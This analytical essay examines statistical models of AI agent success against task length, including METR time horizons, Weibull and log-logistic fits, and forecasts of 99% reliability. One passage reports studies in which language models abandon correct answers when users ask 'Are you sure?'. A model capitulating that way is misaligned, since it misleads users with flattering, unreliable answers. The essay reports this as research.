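Here χ²_q is the sum of q squared standard normal variables, and r measures the noise per token.

Length enters the formula only through r · c², so cutting r to a quarter doubles every horizon without changing the shape of the curve. Only q affects the shape, so two models with the same q would have curves that differ only by a constant stretch in length.

The two researchers tested the formula on eight tasks, including long addition, list reversal and the Tower of Hanoi, with three models and about 200,000 prompts. They fitted r and q separately for each model and task. The curve fitted well in almost every case, with small values of q, while a constant error rate per token did not fit. Because each model had its own fit, the tests do not show whether the models share a q.

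The formula failed completely only for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model switches methods depending on the length of the numbers, and the formula did fit once the prompt prescribed a single method. If an agent uses different methods for short and long tasks, there is no reason to expect its failure curve to keep the same shape as it improves.

Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, directly tested whether such curves share a shape. They gave five leading models of 2025 three kinds of repetitive task: shifting letters along the alphabet, adding long numbers, and multiplying strings of symbols used in quantum mechanics. This produced 19 curves, one for each combination of model and task they ran. A constant hazard fitted none of them, because accuracy stayed high and then dropped more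 sharply than an exponential. Of the four formulas they tried with a sharper drop, a Weibull with κ above 1 fitted best on 14 of the 19 curves.

They then divided each curve's lengths by its own 50% horizon and plotted all 19 curves together. The points scattered around a common line by about 7 percentage points, no more than sampling error would produce, so the plot looked like a pure rescaling. A more sensitive test rejected pure rescaling. Hou and colleagues measured each curve's width, the distance from 80% to 20% success in units of the 50% horizon. A constant hazard gives a width of exactly 2. Their widths ranged from 0.61 to 1.55, with standard errors of about 0.04, so the differences were far too large to be due to chance. But some of the variation must come from the tasks, and all five models belong to roughly one generation.

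The table compares the steepness of these curves with METR's. The ratios follow from the published formulas and widths if the curves in the study by Hou and colleagues are treated as Weibulls.

| Curve | h50/h80 | h50/h99 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's average slope (β = 0.87) | 5.0 | about 200 |
| Constant hazard | 3.1 | 69 |
| Hou and colleagues, widest curve (κ ≈ 1.3) | 2.5 | 29 |
| Hou and colleagues, narrowest curve (κ ≈ 3.1) | 1.4 | 4 |
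| Raju and Netrapalli, q = 1 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Raju and Netrapalli, q = 3 | 1.4 | 2.2 |

In these experiments, a model that completes half of its repetitive tasks at some length is often 99% reliable at a quarter of that length. An agent with METR's average slope would be 99% reliable only at a two-hundredth of the length at which it completes half its tasks. METR's tasks of a given length vary widely in difficulty, and pooling them flattens the curve of success rate against length, whereas repetitive tasks of the same length are nearly identical. The steeper curve on repetitive tasks therefore fits the view that agents' curves on individual tasks are much steeper than the one METR measures.

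Both studies still compare separate tasks of different lengths, as METR does. Their steep curves could arise because the hazard rises during a run or because longer tasks are harder from the first step, and Zhao found both effects on one of the same tasks. In either case, splitting the work should help, but if the hazard were constant, it would make no difference. When Hou and colleagues divided the symbol strings into two parts and had Gemini 2.5 Pro recombine the results, its 50% horizon rose from about 80 symbols to 136. With three parts, it reached 155.

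### Survival models of conversations

Some researchers have applied standard survival models to conversations, where the turn at which a language model fails is known. *Time-To-Inconsistency* covers nine language models. Each began with a correct answer and then faced up to eight challenges, such as "Are you sure?" or a claim of expert knowledge. Failure is the first turn at which the model abandons the correct answer.

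The paper compares Cox regression, which assumes proportional hazards, with accelerated failure time (AFT) models. Given two random conversations, Cox correctly identified which would fail first about 86–87% of the time, and AFT about 87%. But AFT's predicted probabilities were more accurate, with a Brier score (the average squared error of those probabilities) between 0.175 and 0.187, compared with 0.34 for Cox.

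AFT's clear lead in these scores is weak evidence about rescaling. The best score came from a Weibull AFT model, which also has proportional hazards, so a failure of that assumption can't explain its lead over Cox. The Cox score is also suspiciously bad. Predicting 50% for every conversation would score 0.25, and a properly calibrated Cox model should do better. The Cox models also received the features of each turn as it happened, while the AFT models received summaries of the conversation, which may reveal something about how it ended.

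The tests of proportional hazards (PH) are more informative. PH failed for the effect of abrupt changes between prompts (P = 0.03), and more strongly for differences in that effect between models (P = 0.003). The paper reports no test of whether one model's hazard is a constant multiple of another's. The nine models include two generations of Meta's Llama, but the analysis pools all nine and does not compare generations.

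*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) describes a much larger experiment, with 84,540 runs across eight models. It imitates the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one sweet now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the agent either waits or takes the smaller reward and ends the run. The event is therefore a choice to stop, not an error like a failed calculation.

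About 6% of the agents took the reward at the start, and 18% had done so by the end. This implies that the hazard fell from 6% to an average of about 0.7% per step afterwards. The fall could arise because the runs combine models and assigned personalities that differ greatly in patience. Bogdanov and colleagues describe an early spike in failures for two of the models, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B.

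They plotted Kaplan–Meier curves, which estimate the share of runs still going at each step without assuming any formula, and then fitted a regression for the hazard:

log-odds of stopping at step t = α_t + effects of the model and conditions

The terms α_t let the hazard vary freely over the 20 steps. But each model's effect is the same at every step, so one model's odds of stopping are a constant multiple of another's. When hazards are small, this is nearly the same as PH. The regression therefore assumes PH instead of testing it, and an early spike in only some models fits that assumption poorly. The study includes no AFT analysis. It also can't be used to compare generations, because it includes only one model from each family.

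*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) comes closer to comparing an old model with a new one. It gives Kaplan–Meier curves over ten turns for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, before and after safety training. A run fails at the first response whose safety score drops below a threshold. At both sizes, training moved failures to later turns or beyond the tenth. The paper does not test whether the curve after training is a stretched copy of the one before. An analyst with the turn-by-turn records could test this by comparing the turns at which the two curves cross 90%, 80% and so on, down to the lowest percentage both reach within ten turns.

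### From steps to human time

If a task of n steps takes people a time proportional to n^m, a stretch measured in steps is also a stretch in human time. Doubling the number of steps an agent can handle then multiplies all its horizons by 2^m, and a value of k measured in steps becomes k/m in human time.

Under any other relation between steps and human time, horizons that grow by the same factor in steps grow by different factors in human time. Suppose a person needs five minutes to read the instructions and one minute for each step. An old agent has an 80% horizon of 10 steps and a 50% horizon of 40 steps, and a new agent doubles both. In human time, the 80% horizon grows from 15 to 25 minutes, a factor of 1.7, and the 50% horizon grows from 45 to 85 minutes, a factor of 1.9.

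The size of a stretch also depends on the kind of work. Sinha and colleagues measured how many additions reasoning models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Grok 4 managed 384, a factor of 5.7. On METR's tasks, GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes and Grok 4's was 15 minutes, a factor of 1.7.

Even the number of steps does not give a single time axis. Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of additions fixed and varied how many the model did per turn. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma3-12B did worst with turns of medium length. In conversations, steps have no link to human time at all, because a turn in which someone asks "Are you sure?" contains no human work to time.

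The chains also treat the first error as the end of the run, whereas METR scores only the final result. Because agents sometimes repair their mistakes, the hazard of a first error is different from the hazard of failing the task.

To measure a hazard in human time, an evaluator could choose a long software task whose opening part could stand alone as a task, and time people on both the opening part and the full task. Agents would then attempt both, and the evaluator would save a copy of each long run's work when the opening part was due to be finished. Running the short task's tests on that copy would show whether the agent had made mistakes by then, and running the long task's tests at the end would show which of those mistakes it had repaired.

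## Does the shape hold in other domains and in real work?

METR's suite consists mostly of software tasks, so even a stable slope there could be specific to software. In July 2025 METR compared time horizons on nine existing benchmarks, including science questions, maths contests, competitive programming and computer use. It relied mainly on published scores and fitted its usual logistic curve, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice questions.

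### Measured slopes and assumed slopes

When a benchmark had scores for individual tasks, or for groups of easier and harder tasks, METR estimated each model's horizon and slope together. Some benchmarks publish only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to estimate both. For those, METR set the slope to 0.6 per doubling of task length, the average on its own suite, and solved for the horizon that would produce the score.

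An assumed slope can't count as evidence for a common shape, because it sets every agent's h80 to one fifth of its h50, whatever the agent's real results. OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen, is one of the benchmarks with an assumed slope, so its horizons depend on the assumed shape. Horizons on OSWorld and on WebArena, a similar test with websites, were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning but grew at similar rates.

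Assuming the wrong slope also distorts growth in the horizon. Suppose a benchmark's tasks all take about 30 minutes, and its true slope is 1.2 per doubling. A model that scores 50% has a 30-minute horizon under any slope. If its successor scores 90%, the true slope gives a horizon of 1 hour 47 minutes, but the assumed 0.6 gives 6 hours 20 minutes. METR found this error on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems whose real slope is much higher than 0.6. o4-mini's high scores gave it a much longer horizon under the assumed slope, but only a somewhat longer one under the measured slope.

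The measured slopes are more useful. They were consistent across weak and strong models on METR's own suite, on LiveCodeBench and on a mock version of the AIME, an American maths contest. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, task length mattered a lot for GPT-4 Turbo but little for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. The test itself may have caused this change of shape. METR wanted to check for errors in the answer key, which would cap strong models' scores and flatten their curves.

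METR left a benchmark out of its main analysis if more than half the models had slopes below 0.25. This rule is sensible for estimating horizons, but it excludes the domains whose curves look least like those of software. The clearest example is Video-MME, which asks questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes, a slope of roughly 0.15 per doubling of video length. METR extrapolated that accuracy would fall to 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes.

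The problem there may be the time axis. A person looking for one fact in an hour-long video can skip through it, so the video's length is a poor measure of how long the task takes a person. METR also tried using the length of only the relevant segments, on 3,000 questions from another benchmark, and found that GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell by 0.9 percentage points per doubling of that length, with an interval that included zero. Price was no better as a measure on freelance coding jobs, where o1's success rate had no significant correlation with what the job paid.

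### Project Euler

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (Holmes and Schmitt, 2026) offers a more recent test outside ordinary software work. Project Euler is an online collection of problems that require both mathematics and programming, each with a single numerical answer. The study covers 3,840 attempts at 50 problems by 26 configurations of AI models. Human time is the geometric mean of the five fastest solvers' times, counted from when the problem appeared.

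They fitted Ord's constant-hazard curve and METR's logistic curve. For the constant hazard, they sorted each model's problems into six groups by how long they take humans and drew a line through the logarithms of the groups' success rates. The median R² across 22 configurations was 0.92, and for GPT-5.4, which attempted all 50 problems, it was 0.994. The fit was poor for a few models, including GPT-5.1, with an R² of 0.47.

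These fits are weak evidence about high reliability, because on a log scale a drop in success rate from 10% to 5% counts four times as much as a drop from 95% to 80%. GLM 5.1 has an R² of 0.97, yet its h80 is 13 minutes on the constant-hazard curve and 25 minutes on the logistic curve. The study doesn't test which curve better predicts unseen problems.

The table gives the logistic horizons for eight of the 17 models tested without extra scaffolding. The last two columns are calculated from the horizons.

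| Model | Overall success | h50 | h80 | h50/h80 | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15% | 5 min | 2 min | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 50% | 22 min | 14 min | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 34 min | 14 min | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| GLM 5.1 | 66% | 43 min | 25 min | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81% | 1 h 49 min | 44 min | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88% | 2 h 34 min | 1 h 18 min | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 3 h 23 min | 1 h 16 min | 2.7 | 1.4 |
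| GPT-5.4 | 89% | 4 h 17 min | 1 h 21 min | 3.2 | 1.2 |

All 17 slopes are above 1, steeper than METR's average of 0.87. The curves also seem to flatten as models improve. The average slope is about 1.5 for the four strongest models and 2.1 for the other 13.

Either a real change of shape or a pure stretch could produce that. If every model had a constant hazard, a logistic fit would give the weak models a higher β, because most of the problems are longer than their horizons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest model, doesn't follow the pattern, though its horizons are very uncertain. Holmes and Schmitt give no intervals for the slopes, and for each of the top three models, only three or four problems are longer than the 50% horizon.

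The choice of human baseline also affects the shape. Measured against the single fastest solver, GPT-5.4 has an h50 of 2.7 hours, 3.2 times its h80. Measured against the 50 fastest, many of whom probably started late, its h50 is 107 hours and the ratio is 6.2. For Claude Opus 4.6, the same switch lowers the ratio from 3.2 to 2.5. Changing the baseline could therefore reverse the ranking of the two models' slopes.

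Two models also ran inside agent programs that could break up a problem, retry and in some cases receive feedback on whether an answer was right. Retries with a good checker should lengthen h80 by more than h50. This happened for GPT-5, where h80 grew 3.6-fold and h50 grew 2.6-fold, but for Grok 4 Fast h80 grew 3.6-fold and h50 grew 5.4-fold. Each agent program was tested on at most 24 problems, so neither result is strong evidence.

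### The same models in two domains

Three of these models also have published horizons on METR's software tasks. If the mathematics curve were the software curve with time rescaled, the ratio of a model's horizons in the two domains would be the same at 50% and 80% success.

| Model | h50, software | h50, Project Euler | Ratio | h80, software | h80, Project Euler | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
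| Grok 4 | 110 min | 20 min | 5.6 | 15 min | 10 min | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 34 min | 4.1 | 25 min | 14 min | 1.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 719 min | 203 min | 3.5 | 70 min | 76 min | 0.9 |

The ratios differ by a factor of two to four in every row. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is far longer on software, but its 80% horizon is almost the same in both domains. Counting the model's failures on short software tasks as successes, as METR's refit does, brings its ratios closer together, to 2.7 and 1.6.

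The two domains don't share a shape. The most likely reason is a difference in frailty, since Project Euler's problems resemble one another more than METR's tasks do. Progress within each domain could still be close to a pure rescaling of time.

### Agents at work inside OpenAI

Performance on real work is harder to measure than performance on either benchmark, because nobody sets the tasks in advance or times a person doing them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 6, 2026) covers tasks that the company's researchers gave to coding agents. An AI classifier estimated how long each task would take a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

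Success rates generally rose between January and July for tasks in several ranges of human completion time. A pure rescaling of time to failure would produce that rise, but so would multiplying the odds of success by the same factor at every task length. The agents also had help, since people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks over the preceding six months.

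METR's agents get no help from people, and counting only unaided successes would change the shape of OpenAI's curve. Suppose agents succeed on 90% of 15-minute tasks and 60% of six-hour tasks, and people help with a tenth of the successes on short tasks and half of those on long tasks. The unaided success rates are then 81% and 30%, and β rises from 0.56 to 0.72.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), a follow-up with the same main title, appeared on November 18. Udinmwen (2026) reports some of its results in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Without help, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. At METR's average slope, making a task 16 times longer would lower the success rate by as much. If the two kinds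 of task are similar in length, frailty varies widely across OpenAI's work, and the pooled curve for that work should be shallow.

### Naam's comparison

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the November report and Google's model card for Gemini 4 to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do at work. At 80% success, he puts benchmark-based horizons at 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the strongest models available on September 1, he estimates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal 80% horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

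The benchmark side of these ratios is a METR horizon that Naam estimates from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. The ratios of 33 and 41 use the ECI scores of the companies' own models, which correspond to 80% horizons of six to seven hours. This is plausible, because the longest 50% horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November was 27 hours. At METR's average slope, that implies an 80% horizon of a little over five hours.

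The 26.7-hour figure is much harder to accept, because it gives frontier models an 80% horizon as long as the best 50% horizon METR measured for any public model two months later. It is also four times the estimate for OpenAI's own model, so the ratio of 133 combines the gap between benchmarks and work with a difference between models. The ratio of 33 is the better measure of that gap.

Even that ratio depends heavily on a part of the curve where small flaws have large effects. Naam answers the objection that some of the researchers' requests may be impossible. If 15% were, and the rest followed METR's average slope, the measured h80 would fall to a fifth of its true value, but h50 would fall only to two thirds. The estimates of human time could also differ. METR describes its two-hour tasks as taking two hours for a new hire or a contractor, not for someone who already knows the project.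 If the classifier's estimates are based on an experienced OpenAI researcher, it will assign shorter times to the same work, and the internal horizon will look shorter.

### Is the gap a constant factor?

If work differed from benchmarks by a pure rescaling of time, the horizons would differ by the same factor at every success rate. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check. If agents complete 80% of 12-minute tasks and 46% of tasks of around three hours, their 50% horizon is a little over two hours, about 11 times their 80% horizon (h80), which implies a β of about 0.6.

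At METR's average slope, an 80% benchmark horizon of 6.6 hours implies a 50% horizon of 33 hours. The gap between benchmarks and real work would then be 15-fold at 50% and 33-fold at 80%, so they would differ in shape as well as scale. But if the model's benchmark curve is as shallow as the one METR first fitted to Claude Opus 4.6, its 50% horizon is 68 hours and the gap is just over 30-fold at both points. Whether the shape differs therefore depends on the slope, which can't be determined from a horizon converted from an ECI score.

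The gap could grow over time without either curve changing shape, if progress stretched the benchmark curve faster. Naam says this is happening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. His evidence covers only four months. At METR's doubling times of 89 to 131 days, benchmark horizons grow 1.9- to 2.6-fold in that time, so the gap would have grown by no more than that even if OpenAI's horizon hadn't moved. A modest change in the share of impossible requests could have the same effect on the 80% horizon.

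The tasks also changed. OpenAI reported in September that researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level work as the year went on. If the new requests are harder than older ones of the same length, the internal horizon will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Giving each new model the same sample of real requests would remove this problem.

Earlier evidence is mixed. In METR's cross-domain study, computer use had a far shorter time horizon than software but a similar growth rate, so the two differed by a roughly constant factor. But the horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled only about every 20 months. METR said then that it didn't know whether real tasks differed from benchmarks by a constant factor or in their rate of progress. Naam's figures make a large constant factor more credible, but they don't yet establish a difference in rate.

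### Work without a quick check

METR's November update included tasks that a program can't score. According to Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Developers train models by reinforcement learning on coding and maths because a computer can check the answers. Such checking is difficult when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm.

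A success rate of zero can't be placed on a failure curve, because it fits both a short horizon that will grow at the usual rate and a kind of work in which human time barely predicts success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, but they are concentrated in programming and maths, so work that is harder to verify may not have sped up.

Benchmarks can still support extrapolation despite a large gap, provided the gap is stable. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, itself a critique, quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, as calling METR's benchmark the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to span several orders of magnitude, a range that would include a 33-fold gap.

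There is also evidence from real work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discusses METR's investigation of Anthropic and concludes that AI has probably already doubled the pace of progress there. She wrote two weeks before Naam, so she was not responding to him, and the pace of a company's research doesn't measure how often agents succeed at each task length. But her finding and Naam's can both be right. Researchers who can spot a failure quickly lose little when an agent fails a fifth of its 12-minute tasks, and by August OpenAI's research staff were running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of their own.

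## What does a stable shape allow a forecaster to conclude about agent autonomy?

Nobody has measured a 99% horizon directly. But if progress only stretches the success curve, a forecaster who knows the curve's shape can use the trend in h50 to estimate when h99 will reach a given length.

### From h50 to h99

Under the accelerated failure time (AFT) model, h50/h99 is the same for every agent. Suppose it is 64. When h50 reaches eight hours, h99 is 7.5 minutes, and it needs six more doublings to reach eight hours. If h50 doubles every D months, h99 reaches any given length later than h50 by

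lag = D · log2(h50/h99)

The same formula works for any other success rate. The table applies the formula to three curves, using Kinniment and colleagues' estimate of about 3.6 months for the current doubling time. In the log-logistic and Weibull curves, h50 is five times h80, as it is at METR's average slope.

| Curve | h50/h99 | Lag for h80 | Lag for h99 | Lag for h99.9 | Success at ten times h50 |
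|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 69 | 6 months | 22 months | 34 months | 0.1% |
| Log-logistic (β = 0.86) | 207 | 8 months | 28 months | 42 months | 12% |
| Weibull (κ = 0.70) | 408 | 8 months | 31 months | 48 months | 3% |

We can turn these lags into dates by starting from 27 hours, the longest 50% horizon that Kinniment and colleagues measured in November 2026, and assuming that the doubling time stays at 3.6 months. That agent's h99 would be 23 minutes on the exponential curve, 8 minutes on the log-logistic and 4 minutes on the Weibull. A one-month task here means 167 working hours.

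| 99% success on tasks of | Exponential | Log-logistic | Weibull |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | April 2027 | October 2027 | January 2028 |
| 8 hours | March 2028 | September 2028 | December 2028 |
| 1 month | July 2029 | December 2029 | April 2030 |

On the same assumptions, h50 would reach a month in September 2027.

Because horizons grow quickly, large disagreements about their length change forecast dates relatively little. The Weibull h99 is half the log-logistic one, a difference of one doubling, so the dates are about three and a half months apart. If the 33-fold gap that Naam estimates between benchmark horizons and OpenAI's internal ones stayed constant, it would add about 18 months to every date.

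The dates for one-hour tasks are the least reliable. All three estimates of today's h99 fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that task length barely affects difficulty. If they are right, h99 could grow much faster than h50 until it passes 30 minutes.

An evaluator could check a lag without knowing how long any task takes people, by keeping one set of similar tasks and recording when agents first complete 50%, 80% and 99% of them. METR's published horizons allow a rough version of this check for one-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 50% in February 2025, and a year later Claude Opus 4.6 became the first of the nine agents in the earlier table with an 80% horizon above an hour. Between those two models h50 doubled every 3.3 months, so a fivefold gap between h50 and h80 would have meant a lag of about eight months. The extra four months reflect the high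 ratio of h50 to h80 that METR measured for Opus 4.6, which may come from a few failures on easy tasks.

### A stable shape is not a known shape

A forecaster could know that every agent shares one curve without knowing which curve it is. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain" for this reason, and reports that the Weibull h99 is a twentieth of the log-logistic h99, whereas in the table above it is half.

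The two comparisons give different results because they hold different quantities fixed. The curves in the table agree at both h50 and h80. For any such pair, the log-logistic h99 exceeds the Weibull h99 by a factor of (h50/h80)^0.42, which is 2.0 when h50 is five times h80 and 2.6 when it is ten times. For the factor to reach 20, h50 would have to be more than a thousand times h80.

Curves fitted separately to the same results can give different 80% horizons. A Weibull with κ = 0.6, the value Ord considers typical of agents, has an h50 about 1,160 times its h99. For a log-logistic curve with β = 1.13, the ratio is 58, about a twentieth as large. If the two curves had the same h50, their 80% horizons would differ by a factor of about two. Ord doesn't give the parameters behind the factor of 20, so this pair is only one way to arrive at it.

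A factor of 20 is probably too high for a typical agent. Hamilton, whose fits Ord was discussing, found that the two families gave nearly equal horizons at success rates between 20% and 80%. If a Weibull with κ = 0.6 and a log-logistic curve agreed exactly at 20% and 80%, their 99% horizons would differ by a factor of four. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a factor of four moves the date by seven months, and a factor of 20 moves it by 16 months.

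Ord slightly favours the Weibull because it seems more plausible in advance. Hamilton also finds the Weibull more natural but thinks the data can't settle the matter. Easy tasks could settle it, but Hamilton estimates that for failure rates of around 0.01%, an evaluator would need more than 10,000 to 20,000 of them, ideally independent of each other.

Somewhat harder tasks would distinguish the curves better. At the length where the log-logistic curve in the table predicts 1% failures, the Weibull predicts 1.6%. An evaluator would need about 2,400 independent tasks for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and a small share of broken tasks would hide it. At ten times h50, where the log-logistic predicts 12% success and the Weibull 3%, about 75 tasks would be enough. Those tasks would take people 270 hours each for the best agents, but only ten hours each for an older agent with a one-hour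 horizon. However, results on very long tasks are evidence about 99% reliability only if a single formula describes the whole curve, and agents may fail easy tasks for quite different reasons.

One such reason could be a small rate of random error at every task length. Capping the log-logistic curve in the table at 99.5% success, a ceiling METR tried, raises h50/h99 from 207 to about 460 and lengthens the lag from 28 months to 32. With a ceiling of 99% or lower, stretching the curve would never produce an h99, because stretching doesn't raise the ceiling. The agent would need a lower rate of random errors, which would change the curve's shape.

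### How fast will the curve stretch?

AFT relates one agent's curve to another's without reference to calendar time. Nguyen and Fithian point out that an agent's release date also plays no part in estimating its horizon, so the exponential growth on METR's chart is a purely empirical pattern.

Several other patterns fit equally well. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss modelled agents' ability as a function of release date in four ways. On a linear trend, horizons grow exponentially. On a quadratic trend, they grow faster than that. A power law allows growth faster or slower than exponential, though the fit to the data favoured faster growth, and a saturating trend levels off. The four had almost identical errors on METR's results, and their scores for predicting unseen results differed by at most about six points. Moss then calculated when each trend would reach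 a horizon of one month and a horizon of 125 years. The 80% dates below are for a task picked at random, not one of average difficulty.

| Trend in ability | 1 month at 50% | 1 month at 80% | 125 years at 50% | 125 years at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | October 2030 | July 2032 | August 2034 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2029 | June 2030 | September 2031 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | January 2029 | December 2029 | December 2030 |

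The saturating trend almost never reaches either length. The intervals around the other dates are wide. For a 125-year horizon at 50%, they run from June 2031 to October 2033 on the linear trend and from July 2028 to March 2032 on the quadratic. Moss thinks even these are too narrow, because the model treats the human times as exact.

In Moss's model, progress shifts the whole curve along the log-time axis, so the lag formula should hold, and it does. On the linear trend, the 80% date comes 25 months after the 50% date for both one-month and 125-year tasks. On the quadratic trend, the lag is 14 months for one-month tasks and 12 months for 125-year tasks, because the doublings get faster. A stable shape therefore fixes the number of doublings between h50 and the horizon at a higher success rate, but the number of months also depends on how fast the doublings come.

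A METR author objected that the data go back to GPT-2 in 2019 and that some of these trends probably wouldn't fit the early models. Moss refitted all four trends to the combined data and again found them nearly tied, although no smooth trend matched a visible kink in the earlier results well.

Errors in the recorded human times also affect forecasts. In ErnestScribbler's check of November 29, 2026, allowing for them widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. As noted earlier, they could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 but doubling times by less than 10%. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the starting horizon shifts forecast dates by 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months, however far ahead the forecast extends. A 10% error in the doubling time accumulates, and exceeds the error in the starting horizon after 12 doublings, by which time h50 has grown about 4,000-fold. Counting failed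 human attempts would bring dates forward by only one to two months.

The record suggests that forecasters have had more trouble with pace than with shape. METR's January note on the method's limits still described a one-month horizon in 2030 as one of the original study's most important numbers. The trend since then points to 2027. These dates also depend on the definition of a month. METR uses 167 working hours, and using 730 hours of round-the-clock time instead, 4.4 times as many, adds nearly eight months to a forecast.

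A forecast can also depend on the task suite. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. By March she expected over 100 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported 27 hours, close to her original median, but they used a new and harder set of tasks, so their result doesn't show that her revision was wrong.

### What if the shape drifts?

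If the shape changes as agents improve, h99 no longer grows at the same rate as h50. For the log-logistic curve in the first table, the lag would grow from 28 months to 32 if the slope fell from 0.86 to 0.75 by the time h99 reached the chosen length, and it would shrink to 24 months if the slope rose to 1. METR's data can't rule out slope changes of that size.

Moving all the way to the human curve would matter far more. With people's κ of about 0.37, h50 is 93,000 times h99, and h99 trails h50 by nearly five years. Suppose that agents' κ fell steadily from 0.70 to 0.37 over four years while h50 kept doubling every 3.6 months. Their h50 would grow about 10,000-fold, and METR's chart would show nothing wrong. But their h99 would grow only 45-fold, from four minutes to three hours, and would shrink in the last few months.

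On tasks ten times as long as h50, the fall in κ would raise the same agents' success rate from 3% to 20%, so a forecaster who cares about occasional success on a hard research problem should welcome it.

We shouldn't take the human figure literally at 99%, though. It would put people's h99 at 0.06 seconds, and abandoned or spoiled attempts probably flatten the human curve.

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* builds a forecast on a drift towards the human curve. It defines an agent's horizon as the task length at which its success curve crosses people's. GPT-5, for example, did better than METR's human baseline on tasks of up to 4.5 hours, although its 50% horizon was only 2.3 hours. If the agent's log-odds of success are a_A − β_A · log t and people's are a_H − β_H · log t, the curves cross where

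log t = (a_A − a_H) / (β_A − β_H)

As the agent's slope falls towards the human slope, the task length at which agents and people succeed equally often goes to infinity. An agent with the human slope and a higher intercept would beat people at every length. This crossing horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the ordinary 50% horizon over the same models. A curve that reaches infinity on a finite date fitted the crossing horizon better than an exponential did, and put that date in September 2026. Assuming that properly motivated people would complete 80% of 16-hour tasks, rather than the measured 22%, moved the date to April 2027.

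An agent could have an infinite crossing horizon and still perform very poorly. The post's extrapolation of the human curve puts people's success rate at about 3% on month-long tasks, so an agent could beat them at that length and still fail nearly every time. An infinite crossing horizon also wouldn't imply high reliability on short tasks. With the human log-logistic slope of 0.56 that Hilton found, h99 lags h50 by 43 months instead of 28.

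The evidence for the drift is weak. The trend in slopes has an R² of about 0.3, even after restricting the data to OpenAI's models and dropping the oldest ones. Extrapolating the slopes directly gives a date around 2029. Hamilton's fits show no clear trend in κ. According to the post, its choice between the two growth curves also depends heavily on which models it includes.

### How timeline forecasts use horizons

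The AI Futures Project produced the best-known forecasts built on these horizons. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts with an extension of METR's trend and a guess at the horizon needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI that could replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The model then adjusts for changes in computing power and other inputs, and for AI speeding up its own development.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) handles reliability by choosing one success rate, 80%, and requiring a very long time horizon at that rate. Kokotajlo cut his median estimate of the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

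A stable shape lets us restate the requirement at other success rates. An agent that completes 80% of one-year tasks would complete 99% of tasks that take about 90 hours under the exponential curve, 48 hours under the log-logistic and 25 under the Weibull. Someone who thinks an Automated Coder must handle a week's work almost without fail is therefore asking for something close to Kokotajlo's one-year horizon at 80%. But if the shape changes, an agent could meet one requirement without meeting the other, and the model has no separate setting for how often the agent fails on short tasks.

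The pace of growth has a larger effect on the forecast. The AI Futures Project argues that horizons should eventually grow faster than exponentially, because AI systems will at some point outperform people on tasks of every length, and the trend must then go to infinity. Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into 36 months. Under AFT, every horizon would become infinite on the same date, and the lag between h50 reaching 27 hours and h99 reaching it would fall from 28 months to 20. If reliability has a ceiling, horizons for success rates above it would still not exist.

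Evidence that the slope β is steady counts against the idea that β will fall to zero and make the time horizon infinite, but the horizon could still become infinite if ability accelerates. Moss also tried a trend in which the horizon becomes infinite on a specific date, but METR's data had almost no influence on the estimate of that date.

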